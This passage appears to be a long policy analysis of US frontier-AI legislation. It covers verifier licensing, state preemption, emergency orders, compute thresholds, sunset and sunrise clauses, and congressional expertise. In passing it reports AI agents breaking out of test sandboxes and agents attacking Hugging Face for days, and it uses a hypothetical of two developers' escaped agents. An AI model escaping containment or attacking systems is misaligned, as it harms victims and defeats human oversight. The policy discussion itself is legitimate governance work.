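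Verifiers would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to have a finding softened before the Under Secretary sees it. The developer would have 14 days to say what it will do about any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that is enough. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. But the 72 hours start only when the verifier concludes that such a risk exists, so a nervous verifier could delay the referral for weeks by taking longer to decide.

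The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier loses its independence, departs seriously from its plan or uses obsolete methods. A verifier also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate precautions, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This exception rewards verifiers for putting warnings in writing, though some may protect themselves by listing every weakness they can think of.

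Whether revocation keeps a verifier honest depends partly on how many clients it has. Suppose it has n clients that each pay the same fee. A harsh report has a chance q of losing it that one client, and a lenient report has a chance d of losing it the licence, and with it all n clients. Honesty pays if

d × n > q

If q is 50%, the government needs to catch more than one lenient report in ten when the verifier has five clients, and more than half when the verifier has only one. Very few companies are large enough to need a verifier under this bill, so a verifier with a single client is quite likely. Assigning verifiers at random, as in Gujarat, would largely remove the problem by bringing q close to zero.

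The bill removes another reason for care by making licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some immunity, perhaps nobody would take the job, since one lawsuit could bankrupt a small firm. But this immunity is so broad that a careless verifier risks little beyond losing its licence.

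The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are. It could recommend changes but not impose them.

The largest gap is that the bill's section on verification doesn't expressly require a developer to carry out the verifier's recommendations, though the developer must answer them. Unless the danger is grave enough for an emergency order, the developer can apparently reply that it disagrees, file the verifier's adverse opinion, and release the model. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the bill lets a company with a strong incentive to release a risky model make the first decision about releasing it.

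### California's voluntary scheme and the White House accord

California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, also creates independent verification organisations, but no developer has to use one. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating these organisations. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that Virginia has only had officials study the idea.

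Early versions of SB 813 gave companies a strong incentive to take part. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes one that gave civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. Another, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the claimant showed otherwise. The enacted law only makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. This is much fairer to a patient harmed by an AI tool, who might otherwise lose her claim because a firm paid by the tool's maker had approved it. But it also gives companies less reason to buy an audit, especially since a critical one could help the other side in court.

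An earlier version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if a second bill, AB 1405, became law. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol in a public register and would have let anyone report an auditor's misconduct. The final SB 813 drops that condition. A register would still be worth having, because neither the public nor a company choosing among unfamiliar auditors can easily tell which ones have been caught cutting corners.

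On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

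| | FRONTIER Act (bill) | California SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an outside check? | A yearly audit if large; a licensed verifier as well if very large | No | Only by its own promise |
| Who approves the auditor? | Department of Commerce, for verifiers only | Government Operations Agency | Nobody |
| May pay depend on the result? | Not for the yearly audit; left to later rules for verifiers | No | Not mentioned |
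| What can a bad auditor lose? | Its licence, if it is a verifier | Its designation | The client |

The accord covers all six companies without waiting for Congress, and the signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the companies will also meet to set the standards for their own audits. Large companies could easily agree on standards that suit their existing practice and that a smaller competitor can't afford to meet.

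### How an official could play favourites

In August 2026 the White House met privately with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others about the rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy. Companies that weren't at the meeting can't check whether the rules favour those that were, though a private meeting doesn't prove favouritism.

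The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department ways to favour a company that are less visible than an emergency order. The Under Secretary could raise the revenue and spending thresholds, though not lower them. A developer with $6 billion in revenue over three years would escape verification if the threshold rose from $5 billion to $7 billion. The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments of a disfavoured company, with no fixed limit on their number, or find fault with a verifier that had embarrassed an ally of the administration. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote.

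According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and nobody has established otherwise, but Commerce made too little information public for outsiders to tell.

Suppose agents from two developers, Aster and Birch, both break out of a test in the same week and do similar damage. Aster's chief executive has criticised the President, and Birch's advises him. The Secretary suspends Aster's model but sends Birch only a friendly letter.

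A narrow law protects Aster well. The FRONTIER Act allows an order only for an imminent catastrophic risk, so if neither break-out comes near that level, the order is unlawful whatever the Secretary's motives. Written reasons would help Aster's lawyers compare the two cases, and the expiry date prevents the Secretary from simply leaving the order in place. Once the order is final, a judge can set it aside as arbitrary if the Secretary treated similar cases differently without a good explanation.

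These protections do almost nothing about Birch. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" issue an order, so doing nothing is usually lawful. The Secretary doesn't have to explain inaction in writing, and American courts seldom review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. The people Birch's agents might harm next probably don't know they have anything to complain about.

Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside each large department, can look into the friendly letter. They report to Congress as well as to the department's head, but the President can dismiss them. President Trump removed about 17 in January 2025, and a federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

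Congressional committees can demand the letter and question the Secretary about it in public. They tend to do this more eagerly when the other party holds the White House. After the Democratic victories in November, Senator Ed Markey joked about the forests needed to print his party's subpoenas. But Brian Mast, a Republican committee chair, released Commerce's chip-licensing records that month, so party loyalty doesn't always protect an agency. A committee can't reverse the Secretary's decision itself. Congress would have to pass a new law, which the President could veto.

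Officials can also pressure a company without issuing an order, as when the government asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. If the company complies, a court has nothing to review. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew included a study of such pressure, known as "jawboning". A duty to publish these requests, after a delay if security requires one, would do more to check this pressure than a study would.

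### Judges after *Loper Bright*

For 40 years, American judges generally accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may consider the agency's view. If Congress has clearly left a choice to the agency, judges check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave sensible reasons. They still give agencies considerable deference on questions of fact, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

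A broad mandate therefore gives an agency less power than it appears to. If Congress told the Commerce Department to "protect the public from advanced AI", the department might conclude that it could require licences. A developer would sue, and the judge would probably doubt that Congress had created a licensing system with such a general instruction. Under a related doctrine, the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency power over questions of great economic or political importance.

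The FRONTIER Act contains a smaller example. It instructs the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". The Under Secretary might use this to make developers carry out their verifiers' recommendations, which would close the gap described above. Elsewhere in the bill, "corrective action" usually means action by the developer. But here the phrase is in a list of rules about licensing verifiers, and only verifiers hold licences. If a developer challenged such a rule in court, a judge before 2024 might have deferred to the Under Secretary, but today the developer would have a good chance of winning.

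Bullock found the same gap in the earlier draft and wanted Congress to write the enforcement power into the statute, because courts have become sceptical of broad readings. One sentence requiring developers to fix the problems would be enough. *Loper Bright* protects companies from an official who reads the law too broadly, but the public loses some protection if Congress has been vague about a real danger.

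### The states as a check

If Commerce was lenient with Birch, California or New York could still act under its own law. A state attorney general answers to different voters and usually has no reason to protect the President's friends. State officials can also abuse their power, and one with ambitions for higher office may be tempted to sue an unpopular out-of-state company for political gain.

The arguments for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, concern both cost and competence. Representative Erin Houchin warned that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the United States to fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI cross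 state lines. Bullock adds that no state can match the federal government's experience in writing and enforcing complex technical rules.

The competence argument is stronger than the patchwork argument. The patchwork is mostly hypothetical for now, since only California, New York and Illinois have frontier-AI laws, and those laws share much of their text. But the competence argument supports passing a strong federal law more than it supports removing the state ones. Congress hasn't passed a frontier-AI law, and Brad Carson, the president of ARI, rightly describes the states as a backstop while it has stalled.

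Congress came closest to broad preemption in 2025. In May the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state laws specific to AI, as part of a large budget bill. Bullock says it would have replaced those laws with essentially nothing. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The administration then tried to reach a similar result without Congress. A president can't repeal a state law, but an executive order in December 2025 directed the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In March 2026 the White House called for preemption again, which annoyed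 lawmakers in Republican and Democratic states (Bloomberg Government, *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules*, 2026).

The bills since then have become narrower, though not in every respect.

| Proposal | State law displaced | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Most laws specific to AI | 10 years |
| Draft of June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | 3 years |
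| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports, where these concern frontier risks | No end date |
| Reported redraft, November 2026 | Only laws less strict than the federal one | Not reported |

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the June draft would have displaced a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data. The FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't, because that law isn't about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the Act's preemption clause is aimed at the three states' frontier-safety laws and closely related ones. ARI still worries that loose drafting could extend the clause to laws that protect patients and consumers.

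Timing is a more serious defect. ARI says the preemption would begin at once, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. Even on the bill's schedule, the Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers have a year after the first suitable verifier gets its licence. Developers also have a year to publish their safety frameworks. California could therefore lose the power to enforce SB 53 well before a federal replacement was working. Congress could avoid this by displacing each state duty only when the matching federal duty begins.

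The redraft would make the federal law a minimum standard that states could exceed. The FRONTIER Act requires incident reports within 72 hours. As introduced, it would displace California's 15-day deadline and also stop a state from adopting a 24-hour one. Under the redraft, it would still displace California's deadline, but a state could adopt the 24-hour one. Companies would then face more variation between states, and courts would have to decide whether a state law is "less strict" if it has a shorter deadline but covers fewer incidents. These drawbacks are tolerable because states could still respond when Congress or the Commerce Department doesn't.

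Even as introduced, the bill keeps a limited role for the states, whose attorneys general could request the reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules. But if the U.S. Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop. An Attorney General who wanted to protect Birch could sue, settle for a small sum, and perhaps leave the states with nothing to pursue. A judge should have to approve any such settlement after hearing from the states.

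### Safeguards and speed

Safeguards against abuse may slow the response to a real emergency, some much more than others. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two days. A compulsory hearing before an emergency order would have taken longer than that, but an official can write a page of reasons in an hour. Expiry dates, inspectors and legislative hearings apply after the order is issued, so they don't delay it. If a company is only planning to release a risky model next month, there is also time for a hearing before the order.

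The value of early court review is harder to assess. Suppose officials issue ten orders, four of them mistaken, and judges decide correctly nine times in ten. On average, the judges would lift 3.6 of the four mistaken orders, but also 0.6 of the six good ones. If lifting a good order risks a few days of hacking, early review is worthwhile. If it risks the use of a weapon that could kill thousands, early review may not be, and a judge in doubt would do better to narrow the order while hearing more evidence than to lift it.

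Narrow delegation is riskiest in an emergency, because a danger that Congress didn't foresee may fall outside officials' powers. In June 2026, officials had no suitable power, so they stretched export law to cover Fable 5, and the resulting order was fast but clumsy. Congress could let officials stop any frontier model for 72 hours, provided they immediately notify Congress and a judge. An official could still misuse this power, but only for three days at a time, and would have to explain the decision publicly soon afterwards.

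During the summer's break-ins, no official knew there was anything to stop, so no judge or hearing kept anyone from acting.

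## How can a legislature write AI law that does not go out of date?

American courts now expect Congress to spell out an agency's powers, but precise wording about AI can go out of date before a law takes effect. The EU's AI Act narrowly avoided this. The European Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI partly through an annex listing techniques. As Bar-Siman-Tov (2025) recounts in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal did not mention generative AI, which EU policymakers were not yet thinking about. Generative AI dominated discussion by the end of the negotiations.

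The European Parliament rejected the annex. Its list did include deep learning, the technique behind chatbots, so a court might well have held that it covered them. The final Act instead defines AI by what it does, as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. Bar-Siman-Tov also cites scholars who find this definition imprecise, and others who doubt that it will fit future technology. But at least the EU does not have to amend it whenever engineers invent a technique.

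### Duties stated as outcomes

A legislature can write duties in the same way, requiring a result and leaving the method to the company. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer would meet this standard if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The standard would still make sense if developers replaced today's language models with something quite different.

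But it could also permit some alarming gambles. If B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and H the harm, the test is roughly

B > p × H

A developer that expects $50 billion in benefits could take a 4% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe and still pass a test that compares expected harm with expected benefits, since the expected harm is only $40 billion. The more useful the model, the more danger the law would allow, and the people harmed might not be the ones who benefited. Developers also have an incentive to overestimate the benefits, and nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Congress could set a maximum probability for the worst outcomes, whatever the benefits, though verifiers would still have to estimate that probability.

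### Rules that an agency can rewrite

Congress can also leave the details to officials. The U.S. House of Representatives bill gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The Under Secretary must then "update as appropriate" and review the requirements at least once a year. The requirements must cover every topic the bill lists, including cybersecurity, so an unsympathetic official couldn't drop any of them.

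An official could still set a very low requirement on each topic, or decide every year that no update was "necessary or appropriate". Rulemaking also takes months. California's SB 53 gives officials less freedom, because the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions and the legislature must pass them. That protects the law from a hostile agency but makes it slower to change.

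### A computing threshold that only goes up

Suppose that training a model with a dangerous capability, such as planning and carrying out a cyberattack alone, takes 10^26 operations today. If training becomes three times more efficient every year, the number of operations needed after t years is

C(t) = 10^26 / 3^t

If the computing needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in three years. A developer could then train an equally dangerous model with less than 4% of the computing, and a law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would no longer apply to it.

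Section 3 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, lets the Under Secretary "by regulation increase" the computing threshold but gives no power to lower it. This is odd, because the same section tells the Under Secretary to set the threshold at the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If the Under Secretary lowered the threshold, a developer would sue and very probably win, because the word "increase" is unambiguous.

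Thresholds may also need to rise. As chips become cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations, and a law meant for a few very large companies could cover universities. But officials need to be able to lower the threshold as well as raise it.

A legislature can let a regulator update the law's technical thresholds, as the EU has done. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its threshold of 10^25 operations used in training when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including advances in algorithms and hardware. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block an amendment within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its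 model does not present systemic risks. This flexibility makes the law less predictable for companies, but a training method that uses less computation will not by itself exempt a dangerous model.

The largest developers will probably stay above any threshold, because they use better algorithms to build stronger models rather than to save money. New dangers are likely to appear first in their models. But a dangerous capability is still dangerous after a better model exists, and three years later a smaller developer could reach it with 3.7 × 10^24 operations and publish the weights. The delay gives some protection against cyberattacks, because software companies may by then have fixed many of the flaws an attacker would use, but it helps less against a biological weapon.

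Lowering the computing threshold alone would not solve this, because the FRONTIER Act requires a safety framework only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. If computing for the first model cost $100 million, the later developer might pay less than $4 million. The bill's computing threshold also counts fine-tuning but not the extra computation a model may use to answer a question.

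In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. The rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time.

| Time for the computation to halve | Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after three years | Time until 10^26 becomes 10^25 |
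|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

The estimates measure how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a dangerous capability may fall at a different rate. Some improvements may also help mainly in very large training runs. This uncertainty is a good reason not to fix a rate permanently in the statute, but even at the slowest estimated rate, the compute needed for the capability would fall below 10^26 operations almost at once.

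### Reviews and expiry dates

The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the decision with its basis. A fixed date lets outsiders see when an official has missed it. But the bill only requires the Under Secretary to determine "whether an increase is warranted", and any change must wait at least 180 days after publication. Over the combined two and a half years, a threefold annual efficiency gain would cut the computing needed for a capability about 16-fold.

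A better rule would lower the threshold automatically, perhaps by two thirds each year, unless officials published reasons for a different number. If the agency neglected the threshold, the law would then become too broad rather than too narrow, unless efficiency grew more than threefold a year. An overly broad law might burden small developers, so it should let them apply for an exemption.

A sunset clause forces a review by ending the law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. In the opinion article *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI*, Frazier suggests the wording "This law expires in two years unless renewed." He wants to prevent "zombie laws", which remain in force after the reason for them has gone. His example is a rule that truck drivers must place warning triangles around a parked truck, which is hard to follow when the truck has no driver.

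A law with an expiry date can also lapse without anyone deciding that it should. In July 2023 a federal programme to inspect security at high-risk chemical plants lapsed. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. If an AI law had to be renewed every two years, its opponents would have a chance to block it in every Congress. The seven-year term in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on testing frontier models avoids this, but seven years is too long to wait for a first review.

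The Commission's power to amend the EU AI Act's thresholds lasts five years and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Automatic renewal suits a reporting duty, which imposes little burden if it stays in place. Expiry is a better default for a pause on AI development, which could do great damage if lawmakers neglected to end it.

### Waiting until the institutions exist

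A sunrise clause, as Frazier calls it, is the opposite of a sunset clause and delays enforcement until certain conditions are met. He would ask whether the agency has staff and money, whether it has consulted the companies, and whether the companies understand how to comply. Companies can't reasonably follow a technical standard before it is written, as the EU found with its rules on high-risk AI.

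In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the main group of those duties start six months after it confirmed that standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Legislators instead made 2 December 2027 the fixed start date. Companies can plan for that date, but the standards may again be unfinished when it arrives.

The best part of the proposal was its latest start date, because a sunrise clause without one lets officials block a law by doing nothing. A president who disliked an AI statute could refuse to fill the new agency's posts, and the law's duties would never begin. Frazier's condition about understanding is also risky, since a company could claim for years to be confused. A legislature could limit the conditions to facts that are easy to check, such as whether a standard has been published, and start the law on a set date even if those conditions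 are not met.

### Rules triggered by a capability

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Penn State law professor Martin Skladany proposes that legislators decide now what will happen if AI reaches a certain level of capability. They could use triggers, which switch on a rule at a set point, and sliding scales, which tighten it gradually. For example, a law could restrict who may use medical research models as those models become better at designing dangerous organisms. Legislators would not have to guess how fast AI will improve, and developers would know the consequences in advance.

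OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have promised to add particular safeguards if their models reach particular capabilities. Skladany objects that such promises carry no penalties, do not bind every developer, and let the companies decide for themselves what is enough. The FRONTIER Act would solve only part of these problems, because it requires a framework to identify "risk thresholds utilized by such developer". The developer would still choose the trigger, subject to whatever minimum the agency sets.

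Measurement is the main difficulty. A statute could, for example, require extra security once a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task METR estimates it can complete half the time, passed 24 hours. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so neither a regulator nor the developer could have shown whether the model had passed that threshold.

A developer could also stop improving a model's score on the chosen test while making the model more capable in other ways. The FDA's change control plans handle triggers better, but they apply to medical tools with one stated purpose. For frontier models, a law could name the capability that triggers its requirements and let an agency replace the tests. The law should also specify what happens when a result is uncertain, perhaps by requiring the cheaper safeguards once the upper end of the estimate exceeds the threshold.

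Some of Skladany's other triggers depend on AI's effects. For example, unemployment benefits would rise if job losses mounted. This trigger is practical because governments already measure employment. But effect-based triggers are unsuitable for preventing a catastrophe, since they act only after the harm has begun.

### Supervised trials

Lawmakers can also test a rule on a few companies first. The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave each member state until August 2026 to set up or join at least one "regulatory sandbox". This is a legal arrangement, not the sealed computer environment from which AI agents have escaped, and it lets a company develop or test a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the regulator. If the company follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, it avoids fines, but it remains liable for harm to other people.

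Utah announced a similar trial in January 2026. Doctronic's software renews some prescriptions without a doctor, but doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. If they find no serious errors in a class, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%. The trial can therefore rule out a very bad tool but not a moderately dangerous one, and a few hundred trouble-free cases provide almost no evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes.

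Frazier wants legislatures to run randomised trials of AI rules, with some AI laboratories following one set of steps and others following another. He points to a federal rule on sesame labels, which many food producers responded to by adding sesame to more products to avoid breaking the rule. A trial with a few bakeries might have revealed this response.

There are far more bakeries than frontier developers. If six developers took part in a trial, three under each set of rules, the clearest possible result would be all three in one group doing better than all three in the other. Even if the rules made no difference, a given group would come out ahead in this way by chance in one of every 20 trials. Legislators would learn more if the trial compared something frequent, such as how completely companies report minor incidents.

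### Who explains the technology to Congress?

All these tools require legislators who can tell when a threshold or a test no longer works. In 1972, Congress created its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Its board had equal numbers of senators and representatives, and of Democrats and Republicans. OTA produced about 750 studies before Congress stopped funding it in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting the legislature's budget.

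No single body replaced it. The Congressional Research Service writes briefings, and the Government Accountability Office created a science and technology team in 2019 that carries out technology assessments. Fellowship programmes such as TechCongress place technologists in congressional offices, usually for about a year. The fellows help, but many leave just as they have learned how a bill becomes law, and Congress depends on outside funders to pay them.

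Several European parliaments kept offices of this kind. The British one, founded in 1989, is best known for short briefings. In France, 18 deputies and 18 senators sit on the office and write its reports, so some of the expertise stays with the people who vote on laws. The German Bundestag relies more on long studies from an outside research institute.

It is hard to show that these bodies change laws. In 1979 OTA found that vaccinating older Americans against pneumococcal pneumonia was good value, and the next year Congress agreed to pay for the vaccine through Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. Congress might have done so without the study. It also tends to request studies on subjects where it is already considering legislation.

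Experiments give better evidence that information changes what policymakers do. Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters make more people pay their taxes, and those mayors' municipalities were about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. The political scientist Adam Zelizer had staff brief randomly chosen members of an American state legislature on certain bills, and those members became more likely to co-sponsor them. But sending letters is cheap and uncontroversial, and co-sponsoring a bill doesn't make it law. Persuading a legislature to pass a law that costs powerful companies money is much harder.

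A technology office for AI would need to publish short updates as well as long reports, because a long study can be out of date by the time it appears. Major studies by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) often took more than a year. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold during an 18-month study.

The House tried a temporary AI task force in 2024. According to the Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), Speaker Johnson and Jeffries, the Democratic leader, each appointed twelve members in February, and the task force reported in December. Congress has still passed no frontier-AI law, but the task force's chair, Jay Obernolte, and co-chair, Ted Lieu, introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act less than two years after the report. Their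 work on the task force doesn't fully account for these bills, since both men had studied computing long before.

Johnson then refused to reconvene it, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*, and the Democrats formed their own commission in December 2025. The Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission* (2025) said the commission would develop expertise "in partnership with the innovation community". In Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, a review by the investigative news outlet The Lever found that the commission's five leaders had received outsized financial support from AI-linked political groups, executives and investors. Donations don't prove that anyone's advice was biased, but publicly paid experts would be easier to trust.

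### The new caucus and the dispute over a committee

On 19 November 2026, three representatives launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026), the caucus will propose and endorse bills, advise congressional offices, and give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute. After a serious incident, it plans to bring in developers, technical experts and officials to brief members and identify possible responses. Lau and colleagues add that it will use members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to assess the incident's causes.

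The caucus has 26 founding members besides its three co-chairs. Seven of the 26 are Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers notable because the White House opposes regulation. The members include both Obernolte and Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, so they may agree on little beyond modest measures.

The rapid-response role would fill a gap, because members otherwise learn about incidents mostly from the news. But a caucus cannot compel testimony or documents, so after another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the developer could decide whom to send and what to leave out. The caucus should therefore also hear from the victim and an independent investigator.

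Senators Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján asked the Senate's leaders for a select committee on AI, on 9 and 24 September respectively. Luján argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and that caucuses and task forces cannot replace a standing institution (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (Center for American Progress, 2026) favours a committee of both chambers because of the danger of AI that automates AI research.

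Existing committees resist new ones because they fear losing authority. Obernolte met this resistance when he sought a House select committee in February 2025. He told Axios (*What we're hearing*, 2025) that the committees felt he wanted to "steal their jurisdiction away", which he denied. After the 2026 elections, some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select committee, according to a Semafor report relayed by Lau and colleagues. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had declined to rule one out in October. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee, lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not stated his position.

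The committee leaders have reasonable objections to a new panel beyond protecting their own power. A new panel needs months to hire staff, and waiting for it could hold up bills that are nearly ready. Lobbyists would also know exactly which members to concentrate on. In November, the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how to establish guardrails quickly.

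A more encouraging recent precedent suggests that a select committee can help when an established committee cooperates. The House select committee on competition with China had no power to approve legislation, but on 5 March 2024 its leaders introduced the bill to force the sale of TikTok. The Energy and Commerce Committee, which did have that power, approved it unanimously, and the House passed it eight days after its introduction. A select committee on AI could investigate incidents and draft proposals while the existing committees kept working on their own bills.

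The House will probably set out its decisions on select committees in the rules that members adopt when the new Congress meets in January, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026).

### Questions to put to any AI bill

1. Would the definitions still work if engineers replaced today's techniques?
2. If the bill requires an outcome, who measures it, and could a large enough benefit excuse almost any risk?
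3. Can officials lower a threshold as well as raise it?
4. What happens if the agency misses a review or decides to do nothing?
5. If legislators fail to agree on renewal, which protections disappear?
6. Could a president keep the law from starting by leaving posts empty?
7. If a test result triggers a duty, what must the developer do when the result is uncertain?
8. Is a proposed trial large enough to detect the harm that worries people?
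9. After an incident, who will brief legislators besides the company responsible?
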